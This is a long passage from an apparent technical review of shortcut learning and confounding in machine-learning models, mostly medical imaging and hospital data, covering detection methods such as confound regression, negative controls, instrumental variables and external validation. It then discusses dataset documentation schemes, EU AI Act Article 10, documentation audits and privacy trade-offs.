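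The method is less convincing in borderline cases. A skin model was much worse at recognising acne in older patients, but the correlation with age encoding was 0.18 and not quite significant (P = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut was not the cause. For effusion, they had treated a correlation of 0.22 (P = 0.02) as evidence of a shortcut. These results are so close that the acne result is better described as inconclusive. Brown and colleagues also define a shortcut by its effect on fairness between groups, so this version of the test could miss a collection condition that misleads the model equally in all groups.

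*SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 detection methods in one software package and benchmarks 13 of them. Most of these look for information about a recorded attribute in a model's internal features, so a positive result is often evidence only that the model encodes the attribute, not that it uses it. Three of the methods reported a shortcut in every artificial dataset that had none. Requiring at least 7 of 12 methods to agree eliminated these false alarms. But four of the twelve never reported a shortcut in the artificial data, so the rule required seven of the other eight to agree, and it missed the weakest planted shortcuts, which only five methods detected.

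### When a correction adds the confounder

Confound regression is popular because it cleans the features once, before any training. In the invented hospital, it would make the problem worse. Code a night draw as 1 and a day draw as 0. The average is 0.7 on the ward and 0.1 at the clinic, and the correction subtracts each site's average:

| | Ward | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Night draw | +0.3 | +0.9 |
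| Day draw | −0.7 | −0.1 |

The corrected hour averages zero at both sites, so a linear model can no longer use it to distinguish them. But each of the four values occurs at only one site, so a decision tree, which splits patients by thresholds, can learn that +0.3 and −0.7 indicate the ward. Its area under the ROC curve rises from 0.66 to 0.77, the same as that of a model given the site itself. An attribution method would assign all the credit to a feature called "hour, corrected for site".

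Hamdan and colleagues call this confound leakage, and they found it in a model trained to recognise attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) from speech recordings of 126 people. Regressing out age, sex, education and a depression score raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.71 to 0.86. A correction can legitimately improve a model by removing noise, so they repeated the analysis with each speech feature shuffled among the participants. Shuffled features contain no information about ADHD, but the model still reached 0.84 after correction for the depression score alone. The correction had leaked the depression score, which is strongly associated with ADHD, into the features.

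The ten most important features after correcting for depression were completely different from the original ten. A clinician reading the new scores would reasonably interpret them as signs of ADHD with the effect of depression removed, but leaked information about depression was helping the model.

Hamdan and colleagues found leakage only with nonlinear models such as decision trees and neural networks, and more of it when the features were numerous or skewed. In *Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance*, removing sex, age and education slightly improved predictions, and the researchers inferred that the removal had leaked information. Spisak's intelligence model also improved after correction, but leakage is a less likely explanation there because the model was linear.

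Hamdan and colleagues recommend comparing performance with and without the correction, treating any improvement as a warning, and then running the shuffling check. The check missed leakage in one of their simulations, and they know of no procedure that rules leakage out.

Corrections can also remove real signal. In the earlier example, pneumonia raises the brightness of the lungs by 20 and the ward's scanner adds another 20. If 60% of ward patients and 10% of clinic patients have pneumonia, the average brightness is 132 on the ward and 102 at the clinic. Subtracting each site's average removes a difference of 30 points, 20 from the scanner and 10 from the ward's higher rate of pneumonia. Ward patients with pneumonia then look healthier than clinic patients with pneumonia.

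It is often hard to tell what kind of signal a correction has removed. When Spisak corrected the autism model for movement, its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.71 to about 0.70. The model may have lost a shortcut or information about autism that is correlated with movement. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, therefore object to regressing out every available variable and propose first measuring the bias from each choice of variables.

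### Negative controls

An analyst cannot apply any of these methods to the site without a site column. An analyst who suspects that night draws come from a different kind of patient can test this with a negative control. This is an outcome that the hour of the draw could not have caused but that the suspected confounder would influence, such as a broken bone in the previous year.

Suppose that 40% of ward patients and 20% of clinic patients had broken a bone. Because 87.5% of night draws and 25% of day draws come from the ward, the analyst would find

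$$\text{Night:}\quad 0.875 \times 40\% + 0.125 \times 20\% = 37.5\%$$

$$\text{Day:}\quad 0.25 \times 40\% + 0.75 \times 20\% = 25\%$$

A blood draw cannot cause a bone to have broken a year earlier, so the difference must come from which patients had night draws. In the sleep world, where staff picked patients for night draws at random, the two figures would differ only by chance. The control can therefore distinguish the two worlds, which the attribution could not do. But it doesn't show how much of the association with illness is spurious, and it would fail if broken bones were equally common at both sites.

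The knee model that predicted whether people ate refried beans was a negative control of this kind. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a related check for a specific suspected shortcut in images. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays, assigned half of them at random to a "positive" class, and changed the contrast or sharpness of that half. None of the images showed disease, so a network trained to separate the two classes could not learn anything about disease and instead became a detector for contrast or sharpness.

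The researchers then verified that the detectors could not distinguish COVID-19 patients from others in a dataset whose images all came from the same hospitals and period, but distinguished them perfectly once the researchers added a difference in contrast or sharpness between the two groups. Next they tested the detectors on other COVID-19 datasets. In COVIDx, a public dataset, the sharpness detector separated positive from negative images with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84, and the contrast detector with 0.81. In three datasets that medical professionals had assembled, the values were between 0.45 and 0.56.

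This is good evidence that a model trained on COVIDx may rely on image quality. The detectors cover only the two properties the researchers thought of, so a dataset that passes may still contain other shortcuts.

### Masking and editing the image

If a model still works after researchers hide the region that should matter, it must be using something else. This happened when Sourget and colleagues blacked out the lungs. Researchers have also tried to remove shortcuts by masking everything except the lungs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that shortcuts such as contrast and sharpness remain inside the lungs.

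Masking can introduce a shortcut as well. Researchers often remove the skull from brain scans before training a network on them. According to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer’s disease classification*, this step leads networks to rely on brain volume. Brain volume is an established sign of Alzheimer's disease, so the resulting attribution would look medically sensible even though removing the skull had partly determined what the network learned.

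Researchers can also edit the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped markers. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that adds a disease to a real chest X-ray in response to a written prompt. Two radiologists, who did not know the prompts, judged 93% of the edited images realistic. For six of the eight diseases tested, they found the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases.

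Cooke and colleagues added a single disease to X-rays that had no reported disease and recorded how the predictions for other diseases changed. All four existing models they tested raised their predictions for diseases that had not been added. Even Ark+, the least affected, ranked images 20 to 58 percentile points higher for every other disease once a lung mass was present. The researchers conclude that the models use one disease as a shortcut for another, perhaps because diseases often occur together in the patients the models were trained on.

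The editing itself may have caused some of the rise. For most of the other diseases prompted, the radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images, so a model that predicted one may have been right. RoentMod also builds on the image generator RoentGen, and Zhang and colleagues' contrast detector distinguished RoentGen's synthetic X-rays from real ones almost perfectly. Cooke and colleagues saw no major change in the distribution of pixel brightness after editing, but a stricter check would be to process images with a prompt that adds nothing and see whether the predictions still rise.

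Cooke and colleagues also retrained a model on a mixture of real and edited images. Its area under the ROC curve for fluid in the lungs rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on new images from the same collection. On Spanish images, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, and detection of lung masses became very slightly worse. Retraining also introduced a new shortcut. Because each edit had added only one disease, the retrained model tended to underestimate a disease when another was present.

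RoentMod edits the signs of disease in an X-ray but doesn't change the conditions under which the image was collected. To test for a scanner effect, researchers would need a tool that converts an X-ray from one scanner's style to another's without changing the patient's anatomy.

### Testing on data from elsewhere

External validation can reveal that a model relies on a shortcut even when nobody has identified the shortcut. Zhang and colleagues trained one model on COVIDx and another on images collected from the same hospitals and period. The COVIDx model scored 1.00 on test images from COVIDx but only 0.57 to 0.61 on three external datasets. The other model scored 0.78 on its own test images and 0.75 to 0.79 on the external ones, so internal results alone would have favored the model that generalized worse.

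A good external result is reassuring only if the data-collection condition differs in the new data. If a second hospital also had a ward and a clinic, with the same patients and the same schedule for drawing blood, the model that uses the hour would again score 0.66, even though night draws harm nobody there either. If a hospital instead drew blood at night from 40% of patients in both the ward and the clinic, the model would score 0.5. Testing the model at one such hospital would reveal the shortcut, whereas testing it at ten more hospitals with the original schedule would add almost no evidence about cause.

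Hospitals share many practices, such as treating collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so a model that relies on one of these practices may do well wherever researchers test it. When researchers choose external data, it therefore helps to consider how each hospital collected its data as well as how far away the hospital is.

A poor external result is also ambiguous, as with the British COVID-19 models that did badly in Granada.

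### How strong an unknown condition would have to be

If nobody has any idea what the condition might be, an analyst can still calculate how strong it would have to be. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose that some unrecorded condition $U$ is either present or absent, that it raises the risk of illness by the same amount at any hour, and that the hour itself has no effect. The gap between night and day draws is then

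$$\text{gap} = \big[P(U \mid \text{night}) - P(U \mid \text{day})\big] \times \big[P(\text{ill} \mid U) - P(\text{ill} \mid \text{no } U)\big]$$

The first bracket is at most 1, which it reaches when the condition is present for every night draw and no day draw. So the condition can explain the whole gap of 31.25 points only if it raises the risk of illness by at least 31.25 points. The site explains it, because being on the ward is 62.5 points more common among night draws and raises the risk by 50 points, and 0.625 × 50 = 31.25.

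An analyst who doesn't know about the site could conclude from this that only a very strong confounder could explain the association. Hospital staff might respond that wards and clinics do differ by that much. The calculation gives staff a specific claim to judge, but it cannot show whether such a condition exists.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how strong the recorded confounders are. It divides the difference between the raw gap and the gap after full adjustment, rather than a model's prediction, among the recorded variables. In the hospital with a correct site column, the raw gap is 31.25 points and the adjusted gap is zero, so the site gets all 31.25. If the strongest recorded variable in another dataset accounted for only 3 points, an unrecorded one accounting for 30 would be more surprising, though still possible. The method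 assumes that the recorded variables include every confounder, so it cannot detect an unrecorded one, but its results can help readers judge how strong one might be.

### Surrogate variables

Geneticists are often better placed to adjust for an unrecorded condition because they measure thousands of genes in each sample, and a change of laboratory or chemical batch tends to shift many of these measurements together. In surrogate variable analysis, researchers set aside the variation associated with the label, look for patterns that many genes share in the remaining variation, and use those patterns as substitutes for the unrecorded condition.

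This cannot help in the invented hospital example, because a pattern shared across features cannot be found in a single feature. It also works poorly when the batch and the label nearly coincide, because removing the variation due to the label removes most of the evidence of the batch too. A shared pattern may be biological, such as a difference in the mix of cells, and adjusting for it can then erase real signal.

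### Instrumental variables

An unrecorded confounder is less of a problem if something outside its influence changes the feature. Suppose the hospital tries a new rota in randomly chosen weeks, so that the rota serves as an instrumental variable. Staff draw 60% of samples at night in those weeks and 20% in the others. In the site world, 35% of patients are ill in both kinds of week. In the sleep world, 41.25% are ill in the weeks with the new rota and 28.75% in the others. Dividing this difference of 12.5 points by the 40-point difference in night draws gives the correct effect, 31.25 points, without any record of the site.

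Sun, Xia and Liu (2024), in *Data-Faithful Feature Attribution*, combine this idea with feature attribution. Their main example is the effect of education on income. Ability is an unrecorded confounder because it influences both, and an ordinary attribution gives education some of the credit that belongs to ability. They illustrate this with an invented formula in which income is education times working hours, plus ability. For one person in the example, education should receive 0.375 points, but a model trained in the usual way gives it 0.625. (Sun and colleagues print 0.625 and 0.875, having entered one average as 0.5 instead of 1, but the excess of 0.25 is the same.)

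They use the mother's education as the instrument and train two models. The first predicts the likely values of a person's education from the mother's education and the other features. The second learns to predict income from those values instead of the person's actual education. If the instrument is valid, the predicted values carry no information about ability. They then compute Shapley values or integrated gradients for the second model.

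The instrument has to meet three requirements:

- Relevance: it is associated with the feature.
- Exogeneity: it is unrelated to the unrecorded confounder.
- Exclusion: it influences the outcome only through the feature.

Sun and colleagues' derivation also assumes that the confounder's effect simply adds to the outcome and does not interact with the features.

One test of the instrument-based method used records of 758 young American men that included an IQ score and a score on a test of knowledge about the world of work. Both scores were hidden to create an unrecorded confounder, and a model trained with them served as the benchmark. When each man's schooling was lowered by one to five years, the average contribution that ordinary Shapley values assigned to education differed from the benchmark by 55% to 57%. With the instrument, the difference was 15% to 18%. In American census data, using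 quarter of birth as the instrument lowered the estimated contribution of an extra year of school only slightly, from 0.0218 to 0.0206 of the wage measure. The census data had no ability score to check this result against.

The improvement on the first dataset is large, but the benchmark is a set of attributions, not an experimental result. Schooling may also raise test scores, in which case including them would hide part of schooling's effect. The mother's education is a debatable instrument too, since educated mothers may pass on money, contacts or ability, which could raise a son's income without any extra schooling.

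The new scores also no longer describe the original model. Sun and colleagues say openly that they want to explain the outcome.

Good instruments are rare, and it is impossible to prove that an instrument is valid using only data on the instrument, the feature and the outcome. If the hospital had introduced its rota during a winter flu outbreak instead of in random weeks, more patients would have fallen ill in the rota weeks anyway, and the calculation would have wrongly attributed the extra illness to the night draws.

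## Documenting how data were collected

An instrumental variable lets an analyst work without a record of the site, but having the record would usually be easier. In the invented hospital, one extra column, filled in when staff drew the blood, would have shown that night draws were harmless. Several schemes now call for dataset publishers to describe how they collected the data. Most cover the dataset as a whole, but an analyst who wants to adjust for a condition needs its value for each patient.

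### One row of data

Suppose the hospital publishes its table with a short, accurate description. Nurses took one blood sample from each of 1,000 patients, on a ward and at an outpatient clinic, by day and by night, and the laboratory used two analysers. An alert reader might wonder whether the ward and the clinic differ, but she could not check, because the file does not record where each patient was sampled.

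Here is what a fuller record might contain for one patient, next to what the description says:

| Field | Entry for this patient | Description of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Hour (the feature) | Night | Day and night |
| Illness (the label) | Ill | 35% of patients |
| Site | Ward | A ward and a clinic |
| Device | Analyser 2 | Two analysers |
| Operator | Nurse 14 | Nurses |
| Time | Tuesday, 03:40 | Not given |
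| Reason for collection | Routine round | Not given |
| Later processing | 03:40 changed to "night" | Not given |

Only the first two fields have to be given to the model. The others are for people who want to check it. The reason for collection is especially useful because it distinguishes data collected on a routine round from data collected because a nurse noticed a fever. In the second case, the illness influenced the hour of collection. In the pneumonia records, the same field could have separated patients with a normal blood test from patients whose doctors never ordered one.

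A more detailed description would help, though not enough. Suppose it added that the ward had 350 night draws and 300 ill patients, and that the clinic had 50 of each. The reader already knows that 215 patients with night draws were ill, but anywhere from 165 to 215 of them could have been on the ward. If 165 were, the illness rate, adjusted for site, is 28.6 percentage points higher with night draws than without. If 215 were, it is 3.2 points lower. The true number is 210, which gives a difference of zero.

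A table breaking the data down by site, hour and illness at once would answer the question without row-level records. But whoever wrote the description would have had to guess that readers would want that table and not one broken down by analyser or nurse. With row-level records, readers can make whichever table they need once they suspect a problem.

Descriptions of real datasets can hide differences in the same way. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) discusses XTREMESPEECH, a four-country dataset whose documentation it calls otherwise exemplary. In the Kenyan part, agreement between annotators was only 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reader who judged the Kenyan labels by the whole dataset's documentation would trust them too much.

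### What the schemes ask

Electronic components come with datasheets that describe their operating characteristics and test results. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. Their questions about collection cover how the creators acquired the data, with what equipment or software, over what period, how they drew the sample, and who did the work and for what pay. Other questions cover why information is missing from individual cases, how the creators processed missing values, and whether they kept the raw data. If MediQual had answered these other questions, researchers might have learned about the zeros in its data without puzzling over the heart-rate graph.

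Each datasheet question calls for one answer about the whole dataset, and none covers why staff tested one patient and not another. This is by design, since Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not meant for tracking provenance or for proving what a dataset contains. They mainly want datasheets to make creators think, and they want creators to read the questions before collecting any data. A creator who does so may still have time to add a column for the device.

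Other schemes followed, including Data Cards, which Google researchers introduced in 2022 as summaries for people deciding whether and how to use a dataset. STANDING Together is a set of international recommendations on bias in health data, and CLAIM is a checklist for papers on AI in medical imaging. Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format that lets software read a dataset's description. The Croissant-RAI extension adds fields about collection and labelling.

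| Scheme | Questions about collection | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets for Datasets | Method, equipment, period, sampling, people involved | Whole dataset |
| Data Cards | Source, platform, dates, criteria for including data | Each method of collection |
| STANDING Together | Origin and purpose of the data, who is missing, how groups are defined | Dataset and groups of patients |
| CLAIM | Data sources, selection of cases, imaging protocol, processing, annotators | One study |
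| Croissant with Croissant-RAI | Type and period of collection, annotation, processing | Dataset, with a description of each column |

None of these schemes requires a record for each data point. Croissant describes the columns a dataset has, so it would make a scanner column easy to find, but only if someone had already created one. *SIEVE* (2025) adds that such formats work only if the people who provide datasets adopt them.

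Software can record the later processing automatically. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that records which person or program carried out each step on which file, and writes some of its metadata into Croissant fields. It tracks the dataset as a whole, and a separate tool handles finer tracking. Neither kind of tracking would recover what happened on the ward before the data reached a computer.

Muthu and Shalen (2026), in *VIDS*, propose a standard for medical images in which each annotation has a small file identifying the annotator, the software, the date and any later review. In their example, a radiologist with eight years' experience spent 18 minutes outlining a nodule, and a senior colleague approved the result. Such records could help with the glaucoma photographs, where disc size may have misled the experts, because an analyst could compare one expert's labels with another's. However,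 an annotation needs only a code for the annotator and the name of the software to pass the automatic check, and Muthu and Shalen acknowledge that their format makes a bad dataset's faults visible but does not correct them.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

European law will make some of this documentation compulsory. Article 10 of the AI Act applies to the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or serve as safety components of medical devices. Providers must have data governance practices that cover how they collected the data, where the data came from and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. These practices must also cover how the data are prepared, including annotation, labelling and cleaning.

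Asking why the data were originally collected is useful, as the reuse of MediQual's records showed. But Article 10 doesn't require a record for each data point, and a provider could meet it with a good description of the dataset as a whole. The details go mainly into technical documentation for regulators, so a doctor looking at an attribution might never see them.

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Nobody can yet measure what Article 10 changes in practice, because these duties have not started.

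### What to state beside a score

A reader may see the attribution but never the dataset, so what researchers report with a score also matters. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use additive attributions such as Shapley values. The first three items define the question by specifying the model and its output, what counts as a feature, and the reference the method compares the prediction to. The next four define the method, including how it treats missing features and how precise its approximation is. The last three concern evidence: whether the attribution changes when someone scrambles the model or its training labels, how well it passes tests of faithfulness and stability, and which known problems apply.

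Much of the confusion over marginal and conditional scores would disappear if researchers answered the item on missing features, but none of the ten items covers how the data were collected. Correct answers to the whole checklist for the night-draw score of +18.75 would be the same in the site world and the sleep world, unless the writer happened to mention the two sites when describing the training data.

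The last item could include a warning, since Sarpong and Commey list causal misreading among the known problems and confounding among the open ones. In their worked example, a model predicts loan default from 14 columns, and under this item they report a correlation of 0.71 between income and debt-to-income ratio. They don't say whose loans are in the data. If a lender has repayment records only for applicants it approved, selection could make a feature look protective. An eleventh item could cover which collection conditions are recorded for each case, which ones people familiar with the data believe are missing, and whether anyone has tested for them.

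The checklist is a proposal, not an agreed standard. It is meant to help other researchers reproduce and judge an attribution, so a completed checklist might mean little to a nurse or a loan officer.

### What published datasets record

In the largest audit here, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) examined all 24,065 datasets that were on the sharing platform Hugging Face in March 2023. The platform's suggested template for a dataset card has places for the collection process, the annotators and known limitations such as annotation artefacts. Only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with anything in it, but these accounted for 95% of downloads, so a popular dataset usually has some documentation.

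Dataset cards vary widely in how complete they are. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with cards, 86% of the cards had text in all five main sections, compared with 7.9% of the cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. Even in the top 100, the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. Five people rated 150 randomly chosen cards on a scale up to 5. The average was 2.92 for the description of the dataset but only 1.21 for the account of preprocessing, the stage at which MediQual's zeros arose.

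Yang and colleagues measured whether sections existed and how long they were, not whether they were accurate. A card could have a long, accurate section on annotation and still leave out the annotators' instructions, which a reader of the SNLI attributions would need. The audit is also more than three years old, and most of the platform's datasets at the time were for language tasks.

In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where AI training data come from, published an audit of more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, it found licences missing more than 70% of the time and wrong more than 50% of the time. A licence is a short, standard fact with legal consequences. If hosting sites often omit or misstate even that, they seem unlikely to preserve collection conditions such as the wording of annotators' instructions.

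Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about how well data collection is documented. For *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, two reviewers read the public documentation of 16 resources for evaluating language models and found that all 16 documented sources for their material, such as examinations, Wikipedia or Reddit. Muthu and Shalen scored four well-known medical image datasets on whether they recorded the annotator's identity and credentials, the software, the date and any review. The average score was 0.4 out of 5.

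The difference is mostly in the level of detail. "Reddit" adequately describes where a collection came from, but the medical audit checked for information about individual annotations. None of the four medical datasets had a metadata file for each image either, so anyone who wanted to match patients by scanner, as Badgeley and colleagues did with their hip X-rays, would have had to look for that information elsewhere.

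The 8% figure needs some caution because Muthu and Shalen work for a company that promotes the standard they used for scoring, the sample was only four datasets, and information in an accompanying paper could earn at most half a point. CheXpert, which scored zero, has 224,316 chest X-rays labeled by software from their radiology reports. Questions about an annotator's credentials don't fit such a dataset well, though it would still be useful to know which version of the software produced a label.

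### Reconstructing a record later

When a dataset lacks documentation, other researchers can try to write it, but they often can't answer the questions that matter most. *MT-Adapted Datasheets for Datasets* (2020) presents a shorter datasheet for machine translation that experts who did not create the dataset can fill in. It drops the questions about who collected the data and over what period, because publications rarely give these details. It also drops every question about cleaning and labelling, and invites the expert to add anything the creators have released.

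Researchers can recover some of the record from the data alone. *Dataset Collections* (2026) describes a tool for three-dimensional medical images that compares image fingerprints to find overlap between datasets. This would be useful before an external validation, because a test on images that also appear in the training data isn't external. But a full profile of an original dataset requires information that only its creators have.

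*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026), an audit of a standard archive of time series, has a good method for recording such reconstructions. It tags each entry with the type of evidence behind it, such as a passage in a source, a calculation on the data files, or the auditor's own inference. If the sources don't answer a question, the entry reads "unknown" or "undocumented". The auditors treat a fluent but unsupported story about a dataset's origin as a defect. Under this method, the intensive-care explanation of the asthma rule would be tagged as inference.

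### Do engineers notice more with a datasheet?

A record of how data were collected prevents mistakes only if someone uses it. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help engineers notice ethical problems in unfamiliar data. She gave 23 machine-learning engineers and students a task for a fictional jewellery chain that wanted to recognise repeat thieves on camera. They all received 171 photographs of faces, chosen so that about 71% showed men and 89% showed white people. Eleven participants, selected at random, also received a datasheet, where they could read that most of the people in the source were white and male and that they might not have agreed to the use of their pictures.

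Participants thought aloud for about 25 minutes while planning their work. Of the 11 people with a datasheet, 7 raised an ethical issue without being asked, compared with 4 of the 12 without a datasheet. Four of the seven did so while reading the datasheet. When Boyd later asked everyone directly about ethical or legal problems, nearly all who had not yet mentioned one then did. This suggests that most participants already had the relevant knowledge and the datasheet mainly prompted some of them to apply it sooner.

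The numbers are too small to be sure even of that. If the same 11 people would have spoken up with or without the datasheet, random assignment would put seven or more of them in the datasheet group about 15% of the time. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were thinking about bias in policing.

The participants' comments are more relevant to collection conditions than the counts are. One participant read that every picture contained at least one face and wanted to ask how the dataset's creators had determined this. The participant reasoned that if a program had picked out the faces, the dataset might contain only faces that are easy to recognise. The datasheet didn't point out this selection effect. The participant inferred it from a general statement about the data, which is some evidence that even a dataset-level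 description can prompt readers to consider such effects. The same person also wanted to know why some pictures had been removed.

That participant was also somewhat reassured that the datasheet existed, thinking that somebody had probably already raised the concerns about the data. This is a drawback of datasheets, since a polished document can make a dataset seem safer than it is. This participant still went on to examine the dataset critically, but a busier reader might not have.

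Boyd didn't give her participants attributions or ask them to explain why a feature predicts a label. Both groups could see the unbalanced photographs, whereas an unrecorded condition may leave no visible sign in the data. Her participants also built models, while many people who read attributions only use models. Whether a datasheet would stop a doctor from misreading a score is therefore still untested.

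### Documents that nobody reads

Ten of Boyd's 11 participants read at least part of their datasheet, which is encouraging, but they were paid volunteers with only a few things to look at. One read all of it while joking that much of it was irrelevant to the task. The participant who didn't open the datasheet mentioned no ethical problems, even when asked.

In practice, the documents often don't exist or don't suit the people who need them. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports interviews with 14 practitioners at a large technology company, who also tried to answer questions from a datasheet. It describes their documentation as "largely ad hoc and myopic". *Healthsheet* (2022), which adapts datasheets to health data, likewise found that datasheets were used inconsistently despite incentives to adopt them.

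When data-collection conditions are recorded for each row, a program can test every condition against the predictions, as in the partial confounder test, and display a warning next to the score if the test flags one. Readers would then not have to open a separate document to find the problem, but the program cannot test conditions that have no column.

### The cost of recording

Gebru and colleagues admit that datasheets take time, and that the answers may expose an organisation to legal risk or reveal trade secrets. Recording facts about every data point may take less work than it sounds, because machines already produce many of them. Scanners write their model and settings into the image file, and laboratory systems store the time of each sample. Often, most of the work is keeping these fields attached to the data during export.

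Practitioners in the interviews wanted documentation that fits into the tools they already use, which suggests automating it. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because dataset creators would no longer have to reflect on what they are doing. Both views can be right, since software can record which scanner took an image, but someone who knows the hospital has to explain why the emergency department has its own.

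The reason for a test is the field that takes the most work to record, because a doctor or nurse has to enter it. Busy staff may choose "routine" every time. Adjusting for a record with many errors leaves much of the confounding in place, as happened with the site column that was right 80% of the time. It may be better to collect accurate reasons for a random sample of tests than careless ones for all of them.

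### Privacy

Organisations that remove sites, exact times and nurses' names from their data usually have good reasons, because together these details could identify a patient or show which nurse made mistakes. But they can often keep the information that matters for confounding. For example, replacing each hospital's name with a code still lets an analyst compare patients from the same site without knowing which hospital it is.

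Dates are harder to anonymize. A hospital can shift all of a patient's dates by the same random number of weeks, which preserves the hour, the weekday and the time between tests. But this hides whether a scan took place before or after the hospital replaced its scanner, so the analyst would also need a coded column for the device.

Four radiologists read each chest scan in the LIDC-IDRI collection, but the published data don't identify them individually, so an analyst can't trace an odd label to one person's habits. Muthu and Shalen offered a partial remedy when they converted 100 of these patients' scans to their own format. They removed 66 fields containing protected health information from the image files, kept all the others, and listed the annotators as a panel of radiologists rather than inventing individuals.

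Codes reduce the risk but don't eliminate it, particularly for small clinics and rare diseases. A hospital can instead keep the sensitive columns to itself and run tests for outsiders. For example, a researcher could send in the model's predictions and receive only the P value of a confounder test. No patient data would leave the hospital, but the researcher would have to trust the hospital's records and calculations.

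### Conditions that nobody thought to note

People can record only the conditions they have noticed. For example, the emergency department's X-rays at Mount Sinai had black and white reversed, and no form there would have had a field for that.

Recording general fields such as site, device, operator and time can help control for conditions that nobody has identified. If a hospital reverses every image from one department, comparing patients within each department removes the effect, even if nobody knows about the reversal. The same approach works for differences in manufacturer, room lighting or how staff position patients, as long as the condition is the same for all patients who share a value of the field.

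This fails when the data-collection condition varies from patient to patient. Two patients may be on the same ward with the same nurse at the same hour, but if one looks sicker to the doctor, that impression can decide who gets a blood test. The impression appears in the data only if the doctor writes it down when ordering the test.
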